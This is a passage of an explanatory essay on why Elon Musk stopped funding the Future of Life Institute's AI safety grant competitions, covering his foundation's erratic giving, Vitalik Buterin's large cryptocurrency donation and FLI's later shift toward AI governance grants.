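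If Musk thought that AI would arrive whatever researchers said about it, owning a leading laboratory would seem to give him more control over the result than paying professors to study it. That could explain why he moved from funding safety research to building the technology. On this view, he still worried about the dangers of AI but had changed his mind about how to deal with them.

The dates of Musk's AI ventures only partly fit the end of his giving to FLI. He was already a founder of OpenAI when FLI launched its second round with his money, and he had stopped donating to OpenAI by then. xAI was founded two years after his last known gift to FLI, too late to explain why there was no third competition in 2020 or 2021. It is a much better explanation for why nothing has followed since. An owner of an AI company has a reason not to fund research into how governments should restrain AI companies,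 although some owners have funded it.

The current version of the Future of Life Institute's *Finances* page rules out donations from any company trying to build artificial general intelligence and names two, Anthropic and "Elon Musk's SpaceXAI". An earlier version had the same rule without naming anyone. The rule concerns companies, and FLI does not list Musk or his foundation among the donors it would refuse.

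### The Musk Foundation gives irregularly

Musk and his brother Kimbal started the foundation in 2001 and endowed it with about $2 million in eBay shares from the sale of PayPal, according to the Deccan Herald. Quartz calculated that the foundation gave away an average of $493,801 a year from 2002 to 2015 and had only $57,000 left in 2015.

The Musk Foundation's gifts to all recipients from 2002 to 2015 came to only about $6.9 million, so Musk must have paid for most of the first round in some other way. This corrects the common account, found in Inside Philanthropy's *Musk Foundation*, that the foundation gave FLI $10 million in 2015.

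The foundation grew quickly after Musk gave it 1.2 million Tesla shares in 2016. It paid out $65 million from 2016 to 2018, but most of that went to financial institutions that managed his giving, and outsiders cannot easily trace where those institutions sent it. In 2021 it paid out about $160 million, of which $4 million, or 2.5 per cent, went to FLI, and it ended the year with $9.4 billion in assets. Its two largest gifts that year were $55 million to the St Jude children's hospital in Memphis and $54 million to the X Prize Foundation for a competition on removing carbon from the air.

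A private foundation in the US must distribute about 5 per cent of its assets a year or pay a tax penalty. The Musk Foundation fell short in 2021, 2022 and 2023. In 2024 it paid out 106 per cent of the minimum, according to Grantable, a database of grant-makers, and 82 per cent of the money went to recipients in Texas, where Musk had moved his companies. A New York Times investigation, summarised in Fortune (2024), found that about half of the donations in 2021 and 2022 benefited his businesses, partners or family in some way. Benjamin Soskis, who studies philanthropy at the Urban Institute, a Washington think tank, told the Times that the foundation lacked "any direction or any real focus, outside his business ventures".

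FLI was therefore an unusual choice for the foundation, because it had no obvious link to Musk's companies or to Texas. The foundation names the development of safe AI as one of its five areas of interest, but this has not led to a regular programme. Its 2021 filing lists three directors, including Musk, and no other employees, so nobody has the job of reading a grantee's reports and recommending a second grant. Only 23 per cent of the organisations it funded in 2024 had also received money in 2023, so recipients cannot usually expect a renewal.

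The exception in 2021 may have been related to who was advising the foundation. In 2022 several recipients told Bloomberg that their main contact at the foundation was Igor Kurganov, a professional poker player who had become active in effective altruism. FLI works on AI and biotechnology, both priorities of that movement. But Alexander saw few signs that effective altruism had influenced Musk's giving as a whole, and nothing in the filing connects Kurganov to this grant.

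This explanation makes the gaps in Musk's support look ordinary, and many of the foundation's recipients had the same experience. It suggests that the gaps need not have come from a quarrel or a change of heart, but it does not explain why Musk in particular let a cause he often described as urgent depend on occasional gifts.

### FLI found a much larger donor

Buterin's 2021 donation was an accident of the cryptocurrency boom. The creators of Shiba Inu, a coin that began as a joke, had sent him half of the supply to promote it. CryptoPotato's *Vitalik Buterin Distances Himself From FLI’s Push on AI Safety* reports that when the price shot up, he hurried to give the coins away before it collapsed. He split most of them between FLI and an Indian medical relief fund. Few people were trading the coin, so he did not expect the gift to be worth much, but he says FLI raised about $500 million from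 it.

FLI's tax returns suggest a somewhat lower figure. They show losses on asset sales of $124 million in 2021 and $90 million in 2022. If those losses were all on Buterin's coins, FLI raised about $450 million from coins it had valued at $665.8 million. Either sum is at least 45 times Musk's pledge.

Buterin also attached no conditions to his gift, so FLI could use it more freely than Musk's. FLI used part of it as an endowment that now pays for most of its work. In 2022 its expenses jumped to $379 million and its net assets fell from $537 million to $12 million, which suggests that it moved most of the money to other organisations, probably including the Lightcone Foundation. Kindora's *Future of Life Institute* records a $162.6 million grant in 2025 to establish the foundation, but FLI ended 2024 with only $5 million in net assets, so the transfer may well have happened earlier.

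FLI has since had little reason to ask Musk for anything. It describes its fundraising in 2024 and 2025 as "limited". A donor may also think a few million dollars would make no difference to a charity with an endowment of that size.

Before 2021, however, FLI needed more money. Its other institutional donors gave much less than Musk. Open Philanthropy gave $1.9 million over the years, most of it for the 2015 round, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave $500,000, according to the EA Forum. In 2020 FLI's total income was less than the cost of two grants the size of Dafoe's. So Buterin's gift can explain why Musk gave little after 2021, but not why he started no new programme between 2018 and 2021. If Musk gave after Buterin in 2021, that would suggest that FLI's new wealth had not deterred him, but the returns give only yearly totals.

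### What FLI has funded since

FLI now spends far more on grants than Musk ever gave it. Its grants came to about $8 million in 2024 and $26.7 million in 2025, and governance has become a larger part of its work. It gave The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI policy, €365,000 in 2023, according to LobbyFacts' *The Future Society*. Future of Life Institute (2024), a July announcement, named 16 winners of $15,000 each, chosen from 130 entrants in 39 countries. Six were to design global institutions for governing artificial general intelligence, such as an international agency to monitor its development or a treaty banning unsafe versions of it. The other ten were to study how AI might affect poverty, health, energy and climate. Two months later FLI gave $1.5 million to the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank that scientists founded after the atomic bomb. Federation of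 American Scientists' *FAS Receives $1.5 Million Grant on The Artificial Intelligence / Global Risk Nexus* (2024) describes an 18-month project on AI and nuclear weapons, biological threats, military autonomy and computer security. SAIRC received the same amount for three years.

### Did Musk and FLI grow apart?

There is little evidence that Musk fell out with FLI, and no public quarrel between them is on record. He signed the Asilomar Principles, 23 guidelines for AI that came out of FLI's 2017 conference, and in 2018 he signed FLI's pledge on autonomous weapons. He was still one of its advisers in December 2022.

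FLI's politics did change, and one large donor, Buterin, objected. He explained in 2026 that he had donated because he liked FLI's plans on biological, nuclear and AI risks, and its work for peace and better public reasoning. He thought it had since turned to political and cultural campaigning, which FLI justified by pointing to the approach of artificial general intelligence and the lobbying budgets of large AI companies. Buterin feared that big political campaigns would backfire, for instance by leading governments to ban open-source AI or back one approved company. He preferred to fund defensive technology, and had recently put about $40 million into secure hardware and systems. Musk may share some of these worries, but he has not given them as a reason for withholding money from FLI.

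FLI has also become more critical of people in Musk's position. When it announced its small grants in 2024, its futures director, Emilia Javorsky, said that AI should not "further concentrate power within a handful of billionaires". By then Musk owned an AI company. The remark was unlikely to encourage him to give, but it came too late to explain why he had not renewed the pledge.

Musk kept speaking publicly about AI governance, which suggests that his giving did not end simply because he lost interest in it. In July 2017 he told a meeting of US state governors that governments should regulate AI before it caused a disaster. In March 2023 he signed FLI's open letter asking laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter also asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused, to oversee the most capable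 systems, and to track large concentrations of computing power.

Signing the 2023 pause letter took little effort. Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explains that FLI staff wrote it with advice from researchers such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and that the other signatories learned of it only when FLI asked them to sign. In June 2023 Musk said he "didn't think anyone would actually agree" to a pause (Mollman, 2023, *Elon Musk 'didn't think anyone would actually agree' to A.I. pause*). He started xAI the same year.

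His critics can take this remark as a sign that he wanted to slow down his rivals while he caught up. OpenAI's lawyers made a similar accusation about the lawsuit, and Musk denied it. But someone who sincerely wanted a pause and expected the other companies to ignore it might also have decided to build his own system.

Musk's interest in regulation never reliably predicted where his money would go. Even in 2015, he let FLI decide how much of his money went to policy. A third competition would have required him to fund an institution again, without control over which researchers it chose, while he was putting most of his effort into his own companies.
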